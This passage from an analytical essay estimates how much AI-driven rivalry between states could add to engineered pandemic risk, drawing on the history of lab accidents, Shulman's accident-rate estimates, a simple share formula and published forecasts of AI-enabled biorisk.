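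Most people infected at Sverdlovsk lived or worked within four kilometers of the plant, and the outbreak ended in about six weeks because they didn't infect each other. The accident is strong evidence that a major program can make an elementary mistake and lie about it for years, but it doesn't show how a contagious agent would spread. If the same mistake had released a contagious virus, dozens of infected people would have gone home to their families before anyone felt sick.

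### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957 and returned in 1977, almost unchanged from strains of about 1950. A virus spreading naturally would have mutated much more in that time, so this one had almost certainly been in a freezer. It infected millions of people worldwide. Most of those who fell ill were young and had mild cases, and estimates of deaths vary widely.

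The Soviet Union was among the first countries to report the 1977 H1N1 virus, which made its biological weapons program an obvious suspect. In *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) considered a deliberate release, noting that the program employed tens of thousands of scientists and that experts thought of influenza as a weapon that could incapacitate people. But none of this evidence connects the program to the virus.

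A vaccine project is a better explanation for the 1977 pandemic. In early 1976, a swine influenza outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, led the United States to start a national vaccination program. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins its account of the pandemic with that scare. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that several researchers outside Western Europe were planning live vaccines, and that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution because such a vaccine might spread. Genetic dating suggests that the old virus that caused the pandemic began infecting people again in April or May 1976, and ScienceAlert places its return in or near Tientsin, China. If the virus did return there, it may not have come from the Soviet Union.

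In March 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and elsewhere reported genetic evidence of how natural selection had acted on viruses just before they caused outbreaks. They checked their method on viruses known to have grown in laboratories. The 1977 virus had a pattern similar to that of the laboratory viruses, according to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*. Gigi Gronvall told Zimmer (2026) that this was further evidence of a failed attempt at a vaccine. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, cautioned that samples usually capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

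The 1977 pandemic is therefore poor evidence about weapons programs, but it does suggest that human error with a contagious virus can start a pandemic. If the vaccine explanation is right, people afraid of an epidemic hurried into risky work and caused one. A government afraid of a rival's biological weapons could make the same mistake even if it worked only on defenses.

### Shulman's estimate

Shulman tried to estimate how often a large program working on pandemic agents would accidentally release one. He started with American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. At one federal institute, workers had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers.

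He then applied this rate to the Soviet program. If it employed 50,000 people for 20 years, they worked a million person-years and should have had about 10,000 infections. If only its roughly 10,000 scientists faced comparable risks, there would have been about 2,000. Alibek's memoir describes frequent accidents, including one or two a week during one stressful period, and Alibek thought dozens of workers had died, perhaps more than 100. An older survey found that about 4 percent of reported laboratory infections were fatal. At that rate, 2,000 infections would have caused about 80 deaths, which roughly matches Alibek's guess.

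Most laboratory infections do not spread to other people. To estimate how often one would cause a pandemic, Shulman cites a simulation of a worker infected with a new pandemic influenza, which found a 10 to 20 percent chance that the virus would spread widely. Other models gave 5 to 60 percent. Even at 5 percent, the Soviet program's 2,000 infections would have caused 100 pandemics. They caused none, unless the 1977 influenza came from the program. Shulman argues that this is because hardly any of the infections involved an agent that could cause a pandemic, and workers were vaccinated against smallpox, the main exception.

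He concludes that a future program of this size could be far more dangerous if it succeeded in making the agents the Soviet Union wanted. He doesn't give a single rate but expects an accidental release within a few decades, which would imply a risk of a few percent a year. He thinks accidents are at least ten times as likely as deliberate use. He takes some comfort from the high accident risk, because it makes the absence of an engineered pandemic evidence that no large program has secretly made such weapons in recent decades.

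### How reliable is the rate?

Laboratories have become safer. The American weapons program recorded 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, mostly before modern safety equipment, and Manheim and Lewis think the risk of an accident in a weapons laboratory is almost certainly lower now. But Shulman's rate already includes much of that improvement, because it comes from 1982 to 2003. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) reports that possible exposures still occur frequently in high-security laboratories. A secret program might also be less careful than an American civilian institute, since no outside inspector would visit.

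A more serious problem is that Shulman's figure is based on only three infections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of that figure to nearly three times as high. The choice of incident records affects the estimate just as much. In a related calculation, Klotz (2019) estimated the chance of at least one release into the community if 14 research groups worked on airborne bird influenza for five years. The estimate was 16 to 21 percent using one set of American incident reports and 68 to 87 percent using another.

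We can partly check the chance that an escaped pathogen spreads widely against real escapes. Shulman cites six escapes of the SARS virus from Asian laboratories and three of smallpox from British ones between 1963 and 1978. None became a pandemic. Adding Aralsk and the 1977 influenza, which did become a pandemic, gives one pandemic in 11 escapes, or about 9 percent. By comparison, 60 percent looks far too high, while the simulation's 10 to 20 percent is close. But infections that died out unnoticed are missing from the list, so the real share may be lower. A pathogen developed as a weapon could also be harder to contain than SARS.

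The estimate depends most on a single program. Suppose ten scientists work full time on a virus that has no vaccine and spreads like pandemic influenza. If they have one infection per 100 person-years, and each infection has a 10 to 20 percent chance of spreading widely, they have a 1 to 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year, or 10 to 18 percent over a decade. So even a small program can be dangerous if it works on the wrong agent. The same arithmetic gives an absurd 10 to 20 pandemics a year for 10,000 scientists. Either no program could have that many people handling such a virus, or the infection rate would fall as the danger became obvious.

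The Soviet record supports the claim that large programs have accidents. But so few Soviet agents were contagious that estimates of whether an accident would start a pandemic have to rely on civilian laboratories and computer models. For a large program that has succeeded in making a pandemic agent, a reasonable guess is that the chance of accidentally causing a pandemic is a few percent a year. The real figure could be ten times lower, and no program is known to have made such an agent.

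### Would programs born of AI rivalry be more dangerous?

The risk of a pandemic depends mostly on what the frightened government wants the weapon for. If it wants a fail-deadly deterrent, it has reason to choose a contagious agent, because a few surviving samples could still do enormous harm after an enemy had destroyed everything else. An accident in storage would therefore be unusually dangerous. However, no state is known to have built such a deterrent with a pathogen.

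A government that wants to respond to a rival in kind would probably copy whatever it thinks the rival has. If its intelligence officers believe the rival is using AI to design contagious viruses, its own scientists would study how to do that, even if the belief is false.

Covert sabotage, by contrast, tends to use toxins and crop diseases and needs only a small staff, so more of it would add little to pandemic risk.

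Haste would make any of these programs less safe. A government that thinks it has two years before a rival's AI overtakes it will be tempted to hire people quickly and postpone maintenance. The vaccine work of 1976 is one warning. Another is the expansion of American biodefense research after the anthrax letters, when Manheim and Lewis think laboratories may have followed safety rules less closely. They acknowledge that the causes are unclear, since more research leads to more accidents even at the same accident rate.

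The most dangerous realistic case is probably an existing program that expands into contagious agents under pressure from its leaders. It would already have trained staff, a secure site and a habit of hiding its mistakes. Modern biology might let it succeed where Soviet scientists failed, even without help from AI. But the same progress has produced better protective equipment and faster ways to detect an outbreak, and Shulman thinks safety improvements developed in open laboratories could reduce accidents in secret ones. A weapons program would have a strong reason to adopt them, since its own staff would be the first to get sick.

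## How much of engineered pandemic risk the indirect routes could carry

The indirect share is the part of engineered pandemic risk that would disappear if AI were just as useful in a laboratory but had no effect on relations between states. If the chance of an engineered pandemic over 20 years were 6 percent with AI's effect on those relations and 5.7 percent without it, the indirect share would be 0.3 percentage points out of 6, or 5 percent of the risk.

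Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much engineered pandemic risk comes from the indirect routes. People have estimated the total risk, the part that AI adds by helping attackers, and how much great power war adds to total existential risk. The shares below therefore come from a simple formula and assumed inputs. They show what someone would have to believe to think the indirect routes important, not whether those beliefs are true.

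### Risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar comparison in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He imagines ruling out war between great powers for the next century and asks how much this would reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. He estimates that about a tenth of this risk would go away, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great power war accounts for about one chance in 60. This makes war a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe through other dangers.

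The shares of risk attributed to different factors don't have to add up to 100 percent, because the factors overlap. If Ord could press one button to prevent war and another to prevent the development of new weapons, whichever he pressed second would reduce risk by less than it would have alone.

Ord's tenth covers every kind of existential catastrophe and wars with any cause, so it doesn't estimate the indirect share, but we can use it to get a rough figure. Suppose a tenth of engineered pandemic risk also depends on great power war, and AI raises the chance of such a war from 25 to 30 percent. AI then accounts for a sixth of the chance of war and, through war, about 1.7 percent of engineered pandemic risk. This figure leaves out most of what a frightened government might do in peacetime.

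Stephen Clare's 2022 model, published under the name poppinfresh, also leaves out tension short of war. It estimates a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster due to great power war before 2100, though Clare expects some of the underlying probabilities to change tenfold with more research. The model includes both disasters caused directly by war and later disasters that destroy a civilization weakened by war. In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare gave a wider range for disasters directly due to war, 0.05 to 2 percent over the next century.

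Ord also warns that people can use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, because nearly every social problem has some effect on existential risk. He is also skeptical of stories in which two unlikely disasters coincide. If each has a chance of one in 100, the chance of both is only one in 10,000 unless they are correlated. This objection only partly applies to the indirect argument, in which the two are correlated because AI rivalry helps cause the bioweapons programs. The argument still depends on several uncertain steps, which the formula below has to allow for.

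### A formula

The indirect share depends on how much of the risk comes from governments and how much government activity AI rivalry adds:

share = s × A / (B + A)

Here s is the share of total engineered pandemic risk that comes from state programs in a world where AI affects relations between states. B is the number of program-years (one state program operating for one year) we would expect without that effect, and A is the number we would expect it to add. If all program-years are equally dangerous, removing the added ones removes A / (B + A) of the risk from state programs, which is s × A / (B + A) of the total risk.

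In the cases below, B is 60 program-years, which could mean three programs running for 20 years each. A is an expected value, so a 30 percent chance of 30 extra program-years counts as nine.

| Case | Chance that AI rivalry adds programs | Program-years added if it does | A | s | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 30% | 30 | 9 | 0.4 | 5% |
| High | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 27% |

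In the middle case, AI rivalry accounts for nine of 69 program-years, or 13 percent. State programs account for 40 percent of engineered pandemic risk, so AI rivalry's share of that risk is about 5 percent. The low case could mean a small chance of one new program lasting a decade. The high case is an even chance of something like five new programs running for 20 years. Together with the original three, they would bring the world close to its late-1970s peak of ten programs.

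### Where the inputs come from

All of these inputs are assumptions, but some evidence bears on each.

The most useful figures for s come from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports forecasts from experts and from "superforecasters," people with a strong forecasting record. The median biorisk expert expected 1.4 biological attacks by states and 2 by others that would each kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters expected one of each. States therefore account for 41 percent of these attacks in the experts' forecast and 50 percent in the superforecasters'. For attacks that kill at least 100,000, the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by others, which would make the states' share 80 percent. The experts' median was zero for both.

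These forecasts leave out accidents. The tournament had a separate question about pathogens that escape from laboratories and kill at least 1,000 people, and the median forecasts were 0.5 and 0.68 events by 2050. If we add those and assume that none of the laboratories belongs to a weapons program, the states' share of the smaller events falls to about 36 or 37 percent. An attack that kills 1,000 people could also use anthrax, which can't cause a pandemic. So 0.4 is a reasonable value for s, but the tournament's forecasts don't rule out 0.2 or 0.6.

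Kaufman's *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) gives a reason to choose a lower value of s. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group that he knows of killed five people, but he expects the future to be very different because making a pandemic pathogen takes less skill and money every year. He worries most about people who think the world would be better without humans. They would have no interest in a small attack, so we can learn little about them from their absence from the historical record. If he is right, individuals will account for a growing share of the risk, and s will fall even if governments become no safer.

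Superforecasters in the tournament predicted that seven countries would be thought to have bioweapons programs by 2050, and biorisk experts predicted 10.5. Seven programs over 20 years would make B 140 and cut the middle case from 5 percent to 2.4 percent, while 10.5 programs would cut it to 1.6 percent. But many of those programs would probably make toxins for assassinations and add almost nothing to pandemic risk. If B counts only programs large enough to matter, 60 is a better guess. Even that may be too high, because public evidence doesn't confirm that any pandemic-capable program exists today.

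The evidence is thinnest for A. Between 1946 and 2000, countries started roughly one program per 1,000 country-years. At that rate, 190 countries would start about four programs in 20 years, and a program that began at a random time in that period would run for ten of those years on average. To add nine program-years, AI rivalry would have to raise the rate by a little under a quarter. But the last of those known starts was in 1985. If the rate is now much lower, AI rivalry would have to multiply it several times to add as many program-years.

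### Which input matters most

The table below starts from the middle case, where the share is 5.2 percent, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Lower share | Higher share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI rivalry adds programs | 1.9% (chance of 10%) | 8.0% (chance of 50%) |
| Program-years added if it does | 1.9% (10 added) | 13.3% (100 added) |
| Part of the risk that comes from states, s | 2.6% (s = 0.2) | 7.8% (s = 0.6) |
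| Program-years without AI rivalry, B | 2.8% (B = 120) | 9.2% (B = 30) |

The estimate depends most on the size of the response, then on the chance of any response. Together these determine A, and raising A alone from its low value to its high one raises the share from 0.7 to 18 percent. The share changes only threefold depending on whether terrorists or governments are assumed to be the greater danger. Better evidence on how threatened governments behave would therefore improve the estimate more than better forecasts of biological attacks.

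### Programs that are more or less dangerous

The formula assumes that all program-years are equally dangerous, which they clearly are not. We can correct for this by multiplying A by d, the danger of an added program-year relative to an ordinary one. If AI rivalry mostly leads to fail-deadly deterrents or rushed work on contagious agents, d might be 3. The nine added program-years then count as 27, and the middle share rises to about 12 percent. Since state programs would now carry more of the total, s should rise too, which brings the share to about 14 percent. If AI rivalry mostly leads to small sabotage programs, d might be 0.1, and the share falls to about 0.6 percent.

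Existing programs need a similar correction. Tripling the size of a government's program for ten years has roughly the effect of adding 20 program-years, although the number of programs stays the same. Haste or secrecy could also make existing programs less safe without making them larger. If AI rivalry made the original 60 program-years 20 percent more dangerous, that would be equivalent to adding 12 program-years, more than the nine that new programs add in the middle case. With both effects, the share is about 10 percent. Fear seems more likely to enlarge an existing program than to start one in a country that has none, so a calculation that counts only new programs probably misses a large part of the effect.

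The formula also leaves out some indirect effects that don't involve weapons programs. A frightened government might expand defensive research and have a lab accident, or rival governments might share less information about an outbreak and let it spread further. These would add to the indirect share, but how much is hard to say.

### Double counting

A program that exists because of AI rivalry and depends on AI tools counts toward both the direct and the indirect share. An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the totals. Suppose the risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 if AI neither helps with biology nor disturbs relations between states.

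| | AI leaves relations alone | AI destabilizes relations |
|---|---|---|
| **AI doesn't help with biology** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **AI helps with biology** | 2 | 4 |

Alone, AI's help with biology would add 1 to the risk, and its destabilizing effect on relations between states would add 0.5. Together they add 3, because the new programs have better tools. If AI stopped destabilizing relations, the risk would fall from 4 to 2, so the indirect share is 50 percent. If AI stopped helping with biology, the risk would fall from 4 to 1.5, so the direct share is 62.5 percent. The two shares add up to 112.5 percent, even though a quarter of the risk has nothing to do with AI.

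The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains from cooperation, is one way to divide the increase without counting anything twice. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If the direct effect comes first, it adds 1 and the indirect effect then adds 2. If the indirect effect comes first, it adds 0.5 and the direct effect then adds 2.5. The averages are 1.75 for the direct effect and 1.25 for the indirect effect, which sum to the full increase of 3. By this method, the indirect effect accounts for 31 percent of the total risk instead of 50 percent.

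Someone deciding whether to spend money on calming relations between states should use the 50 percent figure, because the risk would fall by that much if the effort succeeded completely. The Shapley figure is better for a chart that divides total risk among its causes. It is a convention for sharing credit, though, and no action would reduce the risk by exactly 1.25.

The formula for the indirect share follows the first method. If d is 3 because the added programs use AI tools, the extra risk counts toward the indirect share. Estimating the direct share in the same way would count that risk twice.

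### Published estimates of the total

The indirect share is a fraction, so how much it matters depends on the total. Published estimates of the total measure very different things.

Some estimates of engineered pandemic risk cover the rest of the century. The 2022 tournament included questions about engineered pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of humanity, kill at least 10 percent, or reduce the population to under 5,000. In August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity work at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an estimate of extinction risk to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He named a national bioweapons program gone wrong as one possible cause.

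Other estimates cover a few years at most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 and how AI progress would change it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question before and after those people learned how much AI had helped novices in a laboratory trial. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a crowd forecast that also counts outbreaks among animals and plants. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only attackers who work alone. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, gave Wiblin an estimate for AI-enabled viral pandemics in January 2026.

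| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | By 2100 | 4% (superforecasters), 10% (experts) |
| Williams | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | By 2100 | 0.8%, 3% |
| Williams | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | By 2100 | 0.01%, 1% |
| Snyder-Beattie, in Wiblin | Extinction from any biological catastrophe | "Our lifetimes" | 1–3% |
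| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | 0.3%, then 0.2% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Bioengineering causes a major outbreak in people, animals or plants | Before 2030 | 7% |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | One year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with substantial AI help |
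| Moulange, in Wiblin | AI-enabled viral pandemic | 2026 | 1–2% |

Much of the variation arises because the estimates are for different outcomes. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold of 100,000 deaths. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 4 percent is about 0.05 percent a year, which is compatible with a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a much smaller epidemic.

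The forecasters also disagree with each other. In the tournament, the superforecasters' and biorisk experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. In the study by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the initial risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter at 1 percent or more. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* adds that there is little evidence anyone can forecast accurately over decades, and that the tournament recruited experts who already worked on catastrophic risks.

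### How much of it AI adds directly

The risk that AI adds by helping attackers is harder to estimate. In the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI would match the best team of human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. If taken literally, these estimates mean that AI would then account for four-fifths of the risk. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts also estimated that, in a scenario where AI had raised the risk to 1.25 percent, protections on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would bring it back down to 0.4 percent.

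Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different group later that year, after o3 had passed the test, the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent when the forecasters learned the result of the trial. About 5 percent of novices with AI models had completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Either the first group overestimated how much the test mattered, or the second was slow to take it into account.

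The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, so its result is weak evidence of how much help a novice could get now. Moulange also thinks novices are the wrong group to study, because AI gives the most help to people who already have some expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over how much a lack of hands-on skill still holds people back. Moulange's own figure of 1 to 2 percent a year is close to what the experts predicted for a world in which AI had passed the test.

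None of these studies isolates the indirect route, and some exclude governments altogether. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's series of questions on how many people could cause a pandemic leaves out anyone working for a state in an official capacity. A comment under Kaufman's essay describes an Open Philanthropy project to quantify biological risk, which aimed to list changes that would make historical rates misleading. One example was a total collapse of the taboo on biological weapons, making them a normal part of military doctrine. This is close to the indirect route, but a researcher who worked on the project said his part was to estimate the number of terrorist groups pursuing such weapons.

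### From a share to a chance

If the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3 percent, AI rivalry accounts for about 0.016 percentage points of it in the middle case, or one chance in 6,400 a year. That is small compared with most estimates of the risk AI adds by helping attackers, but an epidemic of this kind would kill at least 100,000 people and could kill millions.

The indirect routes' share of the risk can fall even if they remain just as dangerous. Suppose AI raises the total risk to 1.5 percent a year, entirely through individuals and small groups. State programs would be as dangerous as before, but their share of the total would fall from 40 percent to 8, so the indirect share in the middle case would fall from 5 percent to 1. The chance that AI rivalry causes an epidemic would still be one in 6,400. A low indirect share could therefore just mean that the direct routes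 have become very dangerous.

In the middle case, the risk of an engineered pandemic is 0.3 percent a year, or about 6 percent over 20 years. If state programs account for 40 percent of that, 69 program-years carry 2.4 percentage points of risk, which averages about one chance in 2,900 per program-year. Based on Shulman's work on accidents, a reasonable guess for a large program that has succeeded in making a pandemic agent is a few percent a year. Both figures can be right if only about one program-year in 100 belongs to such a program.

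So the risk from governments is probably concentrated in a kind of program that is very unlikely to exist. Suppose AI rivalry has a 1 percent chance of producing such a program, which would run for ten years with a 3 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year. That possibility would add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk over the decade, as much as all the added programs in the middle case combined. An estimate of the indirect share therefore depends heavily on a probability too small to check against history.

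### How AI could lower the risk

AI might also reduce the number of bioweapons programs, which would make A negative. In that case, AI could be a "security factor" here, which *Existential risk factor*, an online reference entry, defines as a condition that lowers the chance of catastrophe.

AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, as well as helping to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that used AI to hide its missile trucks better, or to tell a false alarm from a real attack, would have less reason to look for another deterrent. AI might also help intelligence agencies find secret laboratories more often, and a government that expected to be caught might not start a biological weapons program.

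Better defenses would also make biological weapons less attractive. Moulange argues that attackers would be easier to deter if investigators could tell whether a pathogen was engineered, and perhaps who made it. He makes a similar case for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, because a rival would know that a new strain couldn't cripple a country that had them. A more divided world might even be more resilient in some ways, poppinfresh suggests, because countries with different policies are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

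The formula can include these effects if A is a net figure. If the middle case also has a 20 percent chance that AI prevents 15 program-years, the average falls by three, which lowers A from nine to six and the share from 5.2 to 3.6 percent. If the calming effects were stronger and A were minus six, the share would be about minus 4 percent, meaning that engineered pandemic risk would be about 4 percent higher without AI's effect on relations between states.

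Over the next few years, the indirect routes seem more likely to raise engineered pandemic risk than to lower it. Verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention needs an agreement that its members have failed to reach for decades, and vaccines against whole families of viruses are still in clinical trials. But a government can come to fear a rival's AI without anyone else's consent, even before the technology works.
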